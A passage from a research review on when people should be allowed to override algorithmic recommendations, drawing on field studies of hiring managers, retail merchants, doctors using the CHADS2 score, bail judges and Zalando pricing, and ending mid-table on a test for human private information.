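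These reviews are strong evidence about who predicts better alone, but weaker evidence about overriding, because an expert who is less accurate overall might still catch some of the formula's mistakes. The studies are also old, and the advantage varies by field. In criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons of people with algorithms give mixed results. In experiments, both get the same facts, which leave out much of what a real judge sees, while researchers studying real decisions have to estimate what detained people would have done if released. The tools are also only moderately accurate. In a review of six pretrial instruments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, the instruments scored between 0.64 and 0.73 at distinguishing people who would get into trouble from those who would not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

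To find out whether overrides do harm, researchers have to look at what happened after people made them.

### Hiring managers who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Each firm adopted an online test covering technical skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm converted each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red rating. The firms encouraged hiring managers to use the rating but didn't require them to follow it.

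The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed. Half left within about 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training, so early departures were expensive. Using records of about 266,000 hires, a third of them made after the test was introduced, Hoffman and colleagues estimated that the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%. Managers could override the test throughout, so this estimate does not show whether the firms would have gained more from fewer overrides.

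To answer that, the researchers modelled a manager who values each applicant at

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

where *a* is the applicant's worth to the firm and *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression from the interview. The weight *k* runs from 0, for a manager who cares only about the firm's interest and judges it correctly, to 1. The manager also has some private but imperfect information about *a*. Good private information and a high *k* both lead managers to make more exceptions, but they have opposite effects on the quality of the people hired. If the managers who make the most exceptions hire worse workers, bias or error must be part of the reason.

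Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants compete for four jobs. A manager who hires three greens and one yellow makes seven exceptions, one for each green passed over for the yellow. Hiring four reds would have produced the maximum of 60, so the exception rate is about 12%. Dividing by the maximum keeps managers from appearing to override recommendations more often just because they had few green applicants to choose from.

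The average exception rate was 22%, but it varied widely between managers. At the same location, a manager whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Hoffman and colleagues calculated that a firm staffed by managers who rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one staffed by managers who often made them (the 90th percentile). Locations with more exceptions also benefited less from the test, losing more than half of the typical gain for each standard deviation above the average rate.

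Managers who made many exceptions might have had unusually weak green applicants. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and who started work in a later one. If the exceptions were wise, the person hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than that yellow, although this estimate is imprecise. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than that red, and yellows about 12% longer.

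Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter service in exchange for higher productivity. The firms had recorded output per hour, such as the number of calls handled, for about a quarter of the workers, and Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that those hired by managers with high exception rates produced more.

The main weakness of the data is that they show who took a job but not who received an offer. If every green applicant declined, a manager who then hired a yellow would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. The results held in groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this error is less likely. But managers also chose how often to make exceptions, and all of them had discretion. The study therefore suggests that frequent overriders should override less, but it does not show that the firms should have banned exceptions.

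The type of job also matters. These workers performed a single measurable task on their own, and the hiring managers generally did not supervise them afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's private impressions may be more useful when the work is complex. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals recognised quality that the applicants' CVs did not show.

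### Merchants who kept unprofitable parts

A car parts retailer tested overrides more directly, in an experiment. Its software flagged parts as not worth stocking in a particular store, and the company's merchants could decide to keep them. For each part in the experiment, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchant's decision in the others. The main analysis covered about 4,400 parts. Because of the random assignment, differences in profit between the two groups of stores can be attributed to the merchants' decisions.

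Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report that merchants' overrides of the software's recommendations reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did worse than the software on parts with stable or declining sales, but better on parts with growing sales. Per part and store, their advantage on growing parts was roughly three to four times as large as their disadvantage on the others. The overrides still reduced profitability overall because most of the flagged parts were past their growth stage.

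One plausible explanation is that software that learns from past sales underestimates a part whose sales have yet to peak, while a merchant may know that more cars will soon need it. A declining part has a long sales record, and a merchant who keeps it may be relying on memories of better years. Whatever the reason, the average includes many harmful overrides and a smaller number of valuable ones, so a company that looked only at the average might abolish both.

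The experiment also tested only one kind of override, in which merchants kept parts that the software recommended removing. It does not show whether they would have been right to remove parts that the software recommended keeping.

A trial of this kind also provides little evidence about rare but extreme failures, which are one reason companies keep people involved. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes two cases of unsupervised automatic pricing. In one, algorithms that tracked competitors' prices raised the price of a textbook to $23 million. In the other, thousands of products went on sale for £0.01, costing many small sellers up to £100,000. An ordinary merchant could have recognised either price as absurd. A firm can restrict everyday overrides and still let staff stop an obvious malfunction, but it has to make that exception deliberately.

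### Goals that the system leaves out

Profit is a reasonable measure of what the car-parts retailer wanted. In other settings, an override may look like a mistake only because the system or the researcher left out something that the person was right to consider.

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar et al., 2010) describes a harmless example from a supermarket chain whose software advised store managers on when to order each product. The managers repeatedly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. Ordering early raised the cost of holding stock, which the software was designed to minimise. But the managers also considered the labour of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, which the software's calculations left out. Once the researchers included that labour, many of the changes appeared to be improvements.

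Van Donselaar and colleagues then built the managers' habit into a new ordering rule, which spread the work more evenly than the managers had while keeping about as much stock. The study supports both sides. The managers were right to override the original software, but once the company knew why, it could correct the software and would need fewer overrides.

In medicine, one team of researchers reversed its conclusion after considering the same question. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, makes a stroke about five times as likely. Blood thinners such as warfarin prevent many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. Since 2006, American guidelines have based the decision to treat partly on a simple formula, the CHADS2 score. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A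 higher score strengthens the case for treatment.

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, examined how nearly 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health system treated 113,000 newly diagnosed patients. The researchers searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the score, to separate doctors who ignored it from those who may not have known about it. After that first mention, doctors prescribed somewhat less to low-scoring patients and slightly more to high-scoring ones, but they still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

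To judge those departures, the researchers used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much different patients benefit from treatment. They concluded that doctors were choosing patients about as well as random selection would. Giving the same number of treatments to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed caused. An improved guideline that used more of the trial evidence would have prevented 22% more. Making every doctor aware of the score, without getting them to follow it more closely, would have prevented only about 1% more.

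These estimates imply that doctors should override much less often. But they account only for differences in how much patients benefit, because the trials could not establish how much the harm from bleeding differs between patients. A later paper, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), found that the patients with the most to gain from treatment were often also those most likely to bleed without it. If a blood thinner multiplies a patient's existing risk of bleeding, it will do the most harm to many of the patients the guideline puts first.

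A simplified example shows how this can reverse the ranking. Suppose treatment prevents six strokes per 100 patients in one group and three in another. These are the 2022 paper's estimates near the top and bottom of the range. The bleeding figures are invented and have the same average in both scenarios.

| | Strokes prevented per 100 treated | Bleeds caused, if equal in both groups | Strokes prevented per bleed | Bleeds caused, if proportional to existing risk | Strokes prevented per bleed |
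|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stroke benefit | 6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Lower stroke benefit | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 3.0 |

If bleeding harm is the same for everyone, doctors should treat the first group before the second, as the score suggests. If the harm is proportional to existing risk, they prevent more strokes per bleed by treating the second group first.

Whether the doctors outperform strict use of the score depends on what is assumed about the harm from bleeding. If that harm is unrelated to the benefit, none of them do. If it rises in proportion to the patient's existing risk, more than 90% do, and following the score strictly could be worse than choosing patients at random. The doctors' prescriptions suggest that they were weighing bleeding risk against stroke risk, a tradeoff the score does not include.

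The trials cannot show which assumption is right. Their participants were healthier than the veterans, with a bleeding risk without treatment of about 2.7%, compared with an estimated 5% for the veterans. The trials also had too few bleeds to show how the harm varied. Until there is better evidence, the 14% figure is a poor basis for telling doctors to override less.

The economist Charles Manski had warned of this problem in a 2017 VoxEU article, *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement*. He noted that many medical commentators urge doctors to follow guidelines, but no analysis of patients' overall welfare had shown that this was better than leaving the decision to doctors. In the atrial fibrillation case, a rule based on good evidence about one outcome could still mislead doctors because it left out another.

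### Adjusting a forecast without knowing more

In the workplaces above, people may have had useful information that the system lacked. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, removed that possibility by giving participants the same facts that a statistical model used. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, many of them university students, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, including family background, favourite subject and educational ambitions. They could choose to receive a recommendation from the model or from another person. The researchers selected recommendations that were nearly identical and told participants that the two sources were equally accurate.

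The recommendation became the final answer for some participants, chosen at random, while the others could change it. The option to change it raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66% to 73% and made participants more confident in their predictions.

Their confidence was misplaced. Participants who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time, and their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that couldn't adjust them. The difference is statistically significant but small, and an organisation might accept it if staff would otherwise refuse to use the system. The experiment doesn't show that staff would refuse, since even participants who couldn't make changes usually chose the model.

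The pattern of the adjustments is more troubling than the average, because participants intervened less when recommendations were badly wrong, which is when a supervisor should intervene most. They changed 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations and 64% of the others, and when they changed one of the worst, they changed it by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an emergency brake.

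One would expect this if the worst errors came from misleading profiles. When a pupil with an unpromising background gets an excellent score, the participant sees the same unpromising facts the model used, so its low prediction seems reasonable. Participants also received no feedback to learn from. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the power to override is of little use by itself, but much weaker evidence about a screener with access to a family's full records or a doctor who can examine the patient.

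### The better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to see whether such losses are typical. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, giving 370 comparisons. On average, people using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

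The second figure tests complementarity, so it does not by itself show that overrides do harm. It is more useful to separate the experiments by who was better alone. When the AI was better, people using it did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI by itself. In over 95% of the cases, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this gap is close to a direct measure of the harm from letting people depart from a better system. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations.

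Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with one study that kept the AI's accuracy and the experimental set-up the same across different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Compared with following every recommendation, the participants' decisions lowered accuracy by four percentage points for the hotel reviews and raised it by 17 for the birds.

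The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain both results, but the experiments did not test it. Task accuracy alone could explain some of the pattern. Someone who is right 81% of the time has more correct answers to replace the AI's wrong ones than someone who is right 55% of the time, even if both are equally poor at deciding when to override.

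The losses were concentrated in decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options and combinations of people and AI did worse by 0.27 standard deviations. Most overrides in courts, hospitals and hiring offices are decisions of this kind. In tasks such as writing or making images, combinations did better by 0.19 standard deviations, but there were too few experiments to rule out chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference on average.

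The average shortfall may also have changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. Many experiments used online workers or students, so people with years of practice at a job could do better or worse. The review is therefore stronger evidence that relative skill matters than that human involvement worsens results by a fixed amount.

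### Whether the pattern holds with current AI

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that these experiments mostly involved systems that sort cases into categories, and that they predate the most capable language models. A modern model can explain its reasoning, answer questions and revise its answer, which gives people more ways to find a mistake. But it also outperforms people at more tasks, and in the older research overrides did the most damage when the system outperformed the person.

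The broadest recent evidence is the October 2026 review of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found a similar shortfall. That comparison uses 54 experiments and puts the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 when the eight most unusual experiments are left out. The AI alone beat people by a wide margin on decision tasks, but the two were closer on creative tasks.

In the 2024 review, people who were better than the AI at a task clearly did better with it than alone. In the 2026 review, such people did not gain much from AI, though people who were worse than the AI gained a lot. This weakens the case for giving AI advice to the most capable staff, but not the case for letting them override it, because they will still outperform a weaker system if they only match their own unaided performance.

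Because the review includes only published, peer-reviewed experiments, it lags behind the latest models. The researchers also stress that their comparisons of different types of experiment are exploratory. For instance, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. If the result holds up, some organisations could gain more from dividing the work than from asking a person to check every recommendation.

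*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* summarises a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which a language model alone diagnosed cases more accurately than doctors did. However, doctors given access to the model were not significantly more accurate than doctors using conventional resources, so they evidently failed to adopt many of its correct answers. The paper also describes a study by McDuff and colleagues in which doctors did improve with the help of a language model, so this failure isn't inevitable.

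Some experiments have found that people can improve on the results of even a strong model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. On questions the AI could not solve alone, they also did better with it than by themselves, so they were doing more than copying its answers. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than GPT-4o on its own, but the gap narrowed sharply when people worked with it, so they apparently made up for much of what the weaker model lacked.

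People can also contribute without having the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that pooled the answers of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. Pooling gives each opinion some weight in every case, whereas an override lets one person replace the system's answer. An organisation that restricts overrides can therefore still use its staff's judgement, provided that staff record their judgement and the final decision takes it into account.

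## The case for allowing overrides only where they are shown to help

Under a ban on overrides, the car-parts retailer would have lost the gains that its merchants made on parts with growing sales. The middle view is that an organisation should find out whose overrides improve results, or which kinds do, and allow only those. Its supporters can accept that most overrides do harm, but unlike supporters of general restriction, they think an organisation can identify the helpful ones reliably enough to benefit.

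### A court with 62 judges

The most detailed evidence on whose overrides help comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The paper appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

These judges have a narrow legal goal, which is to release most defendants while limiting misconduct before trial, meaning missed court dates or new arrests. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk from facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges. It recommended detention for the riskiest 16% and release for the rest, often with regular check-ins. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

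The judges had some private information, because the report on each defendant also described the charges in detail, gave the person's race and address, and sometimes included a court officer's warning about mental illness or a threat to a victim. But judges usually made up their minds from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They learned much less about a defendant than Allegheny's screeners could about a family.

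Judges' release decisions are hard to evaluate because a person in jail cannot miss a court date. Suppose a judge and the algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but ten of the algorithm's choices are people the judge detained. Nobody can observe how those ten would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decisions they want to evaluate also determine which outcomes they can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem is common well beyond criminal justice. A bank, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

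The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is unknown. Angelova and colleagues calculated that the share would be 98% if all of those defendants would have behaved well, and zero if all of them would have misbehaved.

### Comparing judges at the same release rate

To narrow that range, the researchers first separated leniency from skill. Some judges released about 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers will override it often, even if the judge and the algorithm rank defendants' risk in the same order. So they compared a judge who released 85% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 85% with the lowest risk scores. If the people the judge released got into trouble more often than those the algorithm would have released, the judge was worse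 at choosing whom to release.

This comparison requires the misconduct rate of everyone below a given score, including those whom judges detained. That rate could be estimated because the court's rota assigned judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place, so the judges faced similar defendants. If one judge released everyone below a certain score, that group's misconduct rate would also indicate how the people whom stricter judges detained would have behaved.

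Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate and extended the trend to 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this at a series of scores to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at each release rate.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes an earlier use of differences in leniency, a 2017 study that applied a rougher version called contraction and found that algorithms could outperform some bail judges. Without near-random assignment, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when judges may have seen facts that the data lack. To get a single answer, it has to assume that the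 recorded facts account for the judges' choices.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

At the judges' own release rates, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

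The 90% figure is fairly robust. When Angelova and colleagues changed the definition of misconduct, the estimation method or the group of defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from about 74% to 98%. The comparison with random choice is much less robust. The share who did worse than random fell to 20% when the researchers counted only missed court dates, and rose to 92% when they extended the trend in a different way. The comparison depends heavily on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. The rate among those actually released was 15.9%, which would mean that judges were detaining the safer people. But the estimate's margin of error extends from about 12.7% to 16.7%, so the judges may have done slightly better than chance.

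These findings differ from those of the trial in Dane County, where the formula alone would have done worse than the judge, but the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the formula's actual recommendations, and its main fault was recommending cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, which rules out that kind of fault. An algorithm can be better than a judge at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them. The judge would then be right to override many of its recommendations to detain, but might choose the wrong ones to override.

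### What the better judges did differently

To find out what distinguished the better judges, the researchers divided all 62 into two groups. The weaker group contained every judge with an estimated chance of at least 90% of doing worse than the algorithm, and the better group contained everyone else. The better group therefore included more than the 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm. Even a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would belong to it. This group handled 21% of the cases. In the better group, misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm, and in the weaker group it was 3.5 points higher. Some of that difference is probably luck, because the researchers sorted the judges using the same cases they used to measure misconduct.

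The better judges did not override noticeably more or less often than the others. Hoffman and colleagues found that hiring managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers, which suggests restricting people who override often. In this court, such a rule would have restricted good and bad judges alike.

Both groups also responded similarly to the facts the algorithm used, but they differed more in how they used other information. An out-of-state address did little to predict misconduct, yet the weaker judges were about 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who had one than a similar defendant who didn't, compared with about 3 points for the better judges. The weaker judges also gave too little weight to an officer's warning that a defendant posed a threat, which did predict misconduct.

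A survey of 28 of the judges is consistent with this. The better judges said they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances when deciding whether to require money for release, while the weaker judges said they put more weight on race. With so few judges, these differences are barely distinguishable from chance.

The better judges were also about 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment as a condition of release and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while the weaker judges were 10 points more likely to require money. If treatment or supervision kept some defendants out of trouble, part of the better judges' advantage came from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. A court could then get some of the benefit by offering treatment more widely, whoever decides on release.

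The weaker judges also reacted more to shocking but irrelevant events. Judges occasionally heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the drop was about 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. The drop had faded by the fourth shift, and misconduct among the people released did not measurably fall.

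### Experience and background

Years of experience did not distinguish the two groups. Judges with more than the median experience were 0.7 percentage points more likely to be in the better group, with a standard error of 11.9 points. The true difference could be anywhere from about −23 to +24 points, so the study does not rule out a large effect in either direction. The study also counted total years of experience, and the city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s, so the result has little bearing on whether judges benefit from having learned to decide without the scores.

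Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives. But the police result was the only statistically significant one among seven background characteristics, and chance alone would produce at least one such result about 30% of the time. It was no longer significant when the researchers analyzed all the characteristics together. A court would therefore have no good grounds for restricting former police officers as a group.

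The better judges tended to be fairer as well as more accurate, with smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. This makes it less likely that the weaker judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

### Blocking the price changes most likely to fail

An organisation can also let everyone propose overrides and block those that look unpromising. Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, tested this approach on its prices. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments there. Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

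Each week, Zalando's algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each specialise in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a larger discount. They may know about a change in fashion that the sales data do not yet reflect. But they must set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can set a different one for each.

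The researchers used the company's forecasts to rank the managers' proposed price changes by the difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. The first experiment covered only the lower half of this ranking, with about 32,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the managers' changes for a randomly chosen half of the product groups, without telling the managers. In those groups, blocking the changes raised prices by about 30% and reduced sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%.

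This percentage is the gain divided by the size of the result without blocking, whether that result was a profit or a loss, so it does not necessarily mean that profits more than tripled. When the researchers split the products by rank, one half would have made an overall profit without blocking and the other half an overall loss. The gain was 58% smaller for the better-ranked changes within this group than for the worst ones.

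The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time the company blocked every human price change in the treatment group, whatever its rank.

| Price changes blocked | Effect of blocking on profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower half of the ranking | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment: all changes | −13% | −29% to +4% |
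| Second experiment: lower half | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second experiment: upper half | −32% | −54% to −11% |

*The figures for the second experiment cover only products for which managers had made an approved price change.*

Blocking all the changes made no clear difference to profit, but blocking the better-ranked half reduced it by about a third. Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should use the ranking to block only the weak changes.

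The evidence for keeping the strong changes is more consistent than the evidence for blocking the weak ones. The second experiment did not clearly reproduce the gain from blocking the lower half, possibly because it included fewer such changes. Both experiments were also short. A discount that clears a fading style in March may save the company from selling the leftovers at a loss in May, and two weeks of profits would not include that benefit.

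The ranking can go wrong because it relies on the company's forecasts, which leave out the manager's private information. If a manager correctly expects demand for a style to collapse, a large discount will look like wasted money under the forecast and rank low. Screening by rank can therefore block the broken-leg cases. The low-ranked changes in the first experiment must have included few such cases, or blocking them would not have raised profit, but there could be more in a less predictable market.

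### Sorting by type of case

Some organisations may be able to use a simpler test than a forecast. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, modelled each salesperson's past pricing at an aluminium retailer and showed salespeople their own model's price. Profits rose, even though the model lacked the salespeople's private information, because it applied their methods more consistently than they did. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, from the same research project, concludes that the model usually sets better prices but that people do better with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients, both of which a company can identify in advance.

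Whether an override helps may also depend on its direction. In Georgia, a risk score from 1 to 10 sets the recommended supervision level for someone released from prison, and the parole officer can choose a stricter or more lenient one. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) used the random assignment of officers to study about 8,400 people with scores near the points where the recommended level changes. Stricter overrides reduced reoffending, while lenient ones had no significant effect.

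The lenient overrides saved staff time without a detectable increase in crime, so they may have been a better use of discretion than the stricter ones. Stricter supervision might have reduced reoffending whoever received it, in which case officers showed no special skill in choosing people for it. To decide which kind of override was better, the state would need to know how much crime the same hours of supervision would prevent elsewhere.

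### How reliably can an organisation pick the right people?

Choosing which people may override is harder than choosing which types of case they may override, because each person provides so little data. Over nearly three and a half years, the bail judges each handled about 610 cases on average and released about 500 defendants. With a misconduct rate of 16%, the margin of error for a judge with that many releases is about 3.2 percentage points either way, which is more than the 2.4-point gap between the average judge and the algorithm. For a judge with only 100 cases, the minimum for inclusion in the study, the margin is about 8 points.

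Angelova and colleagues' data generally couldn't establish whether a particular judge did better than the algorithm, so they estimated the share of judges who did. Their estimate of 10% corresponds to about six judges, but the margin of error runs from none to more than a fifth of the judges.

Judges' past performance partly predicted their later performance. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how much worse than the algorithm the judge would do. For each percentage point of predicted shortfall, judges did about 0.7 points worse in the later half. The researchers estimate a correlation of 0.64 between predicted skill and true later skill, so differences between judges partly persist. But the predictions explained only 8% of the variation in measured later results, so a court that chose judges by their past performance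 could still choose many of the wrong ones.

The study's figures also suggest that almost all of the benefit would come from restricting the weaker judges, and that exempting the better ones would add little. If every judge had followed the algorithm at the same release rate, misconduct would have fallen by 2.4 percentage points. Exempting the better group would have preserved its 1.5-point advantage in 21% of the cases, adding about 0.3 points to the overall improvement. A more sophisticated algorithm using the same facts would have reduced misconduct by 0.4 points compared with the existing one and outperformed an estimated 95% of the judges. At Zalando, by contrast, blocking the better-ranked changes would have given up substantial gains. The value of selective discretion depends on how much the best overrides add as well as how many bad ones there are.

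Slow results make selection harder still. Zalando could measure profits within two weeks, but Assamidanov and Powell had to count arrests over three years. By the time an organisation has enough outcomes to rate its staff, some of them will have left and the system may have changed. The bail court had revised its algorithm several times before adopting the version in the study.

Restricting someone's overrides also prevents an organisation from seeing whether that person has improved. A court can't observe this, for example, once a judge has to follow the algorithm. To keep learning, the organisation would have to allow a random sample of the overrides it normally blocks, as the car-parts retailer did in its experiment, and accept some extra mistakes.

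### Fairness to staff and to the people affected

Taking discretion away from particular employees may also be unfair. The bail judges could be compared because chance largely determined who heard which case. In many workplaces, managers give the hardest cases to the most capable people, whose results may then look worse than those of colleagues with easier work. Rankings also penalise anyone who pursues a legitimate goal that the organisation doesn't measure, as doctors did when they considered the risk of bleeding.

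One alternative is to give everyone the same limited number of overrides and let them choose when to use them. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) calculates when a caseworker should do so. With one override left and two cases to come, the caseworker should use it on the first case only if the gain there exceeds the average gain expected from the second. Waiting makes sense when rare cases offer very large gains, but if all the gains are similar, it makes sense to use overrides early.

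A budget treats staff equally and needs no ranking, but the model assumes that caseworkers can see how much each override would help. Many of the bail judges evidently could not, and a limit would have made them override less often without helping them choose better. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers overrode most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain this, but if a fixed budget encouraged early overrides, people who asked for help late in the year would be less likely to get an exception.

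Selective discretion creates a similar inequality among defendants, since the rota would determine whether they came before a judge who could depart from the algorithm. Chance already matters in a court where some judges release 70% of defendants and others 95%, and binding the weaker judges to the algorithm could reduce that variation. But accuracy is not the only reason for having a judge. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that people are often entitled to review by an impartial decision-maker when the government acts against them, and that someone should be able to override a recommendation based on faulty data. Even a judge with a poor record would need to be able to override the algorithm after discovering that the criminal history in the file belonged to someone else.

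## Whether people know something the system does not

Supporters of broad discretion think staff often know something the system does not, while supporters of restriction think staff seldom do, or cannot tell such knowledge from noise. An organisation that wants to allow overrides selectively has to find out which is true of its own staff.

### When extra knowledge helps in principle

Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a simple kind of override mathematically. Software recommends a price for petrol, the station manager sets a cap based on experience, and the station charges whichever is lower. In their example, the software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80 and refuses to go above $5.00, so the station charges $5.00.

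Their first result is that the cap usually brings no benefit if the manager's rule stays the same while the software gets ever closer to the best price as it gathers data. Suppose the best price is $5.00. While the software has little data and its recommendations range from $4.60 to $5.40, a cap of $5.10 removes some of its worst mistakes. Once the software has enough data to stay within two cents of $5.00, that cap never applies, and a cap of $4.90 would apply every time and keep the price too low.

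Chen and colleagues describe three cases in which more data will not bring the software to the best price. The software may lack information, such as what a competitor is charging. It may use the wrong model, for instance one that assumes demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. A manager who remembers which price earned the most does not depend on that assumption. Or the data may contain errors, which can badly distort a calculation but barely affect a rule of thumb. The false zeros at the Allegheny hotline were errors of this kind.

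The theory fits some of the field evidence. Chen and colleagues note that the car-parts merchants improved on the software for growing products, which have a short sales history. But their model covers people who apply a general rule. Doctors and caseworkers more often claim to know something about a particular person, and researchers can check that claim only by examining individual decisions.

### A test for private information

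The obvious check is to compare the accuracy of people and the system, but this can mislead. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an example in which an outcome *Y* depends on two facts and some random noise:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

Suppose a system predicts an outcome, *Y*, from *X* alone. An expert sees both *X* and *U* but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some random error. The system can then predict *Y* better than the expert because it uses *X* precisely, even though the expert's judgement contains information about *U* that no analysis of *X* could supply. A second expert who saw only *X* would also predict *Y* less accurately than the system, so accuracy alone cannot show which expert has information the system lacks.

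Alur and colleagues therefore compare cases that look the same to the system. Their test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors in the human decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the two decisions. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions are as accurate as the real ones.

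If people know nothing relevant beyond the system's inputs, their decisions should do about as well when shuffled among cases with identical inputs. If the shuffled decisions nearly always do worse than the real ones, people must have been telling apart cases that no algorithm could distinguish using those inputs.

Suppose a hospital has 100 pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair have the same risk score. Doctors admitted some of the 200 patients and sent the others home.

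| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Effect of swapping the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors made the same decision for both patients | 70 | None |
| Decisions differed, but both patients had the same outcome | 20 | None |
| Doctors admitted only the patient who needed it | 9 | Two errors added |
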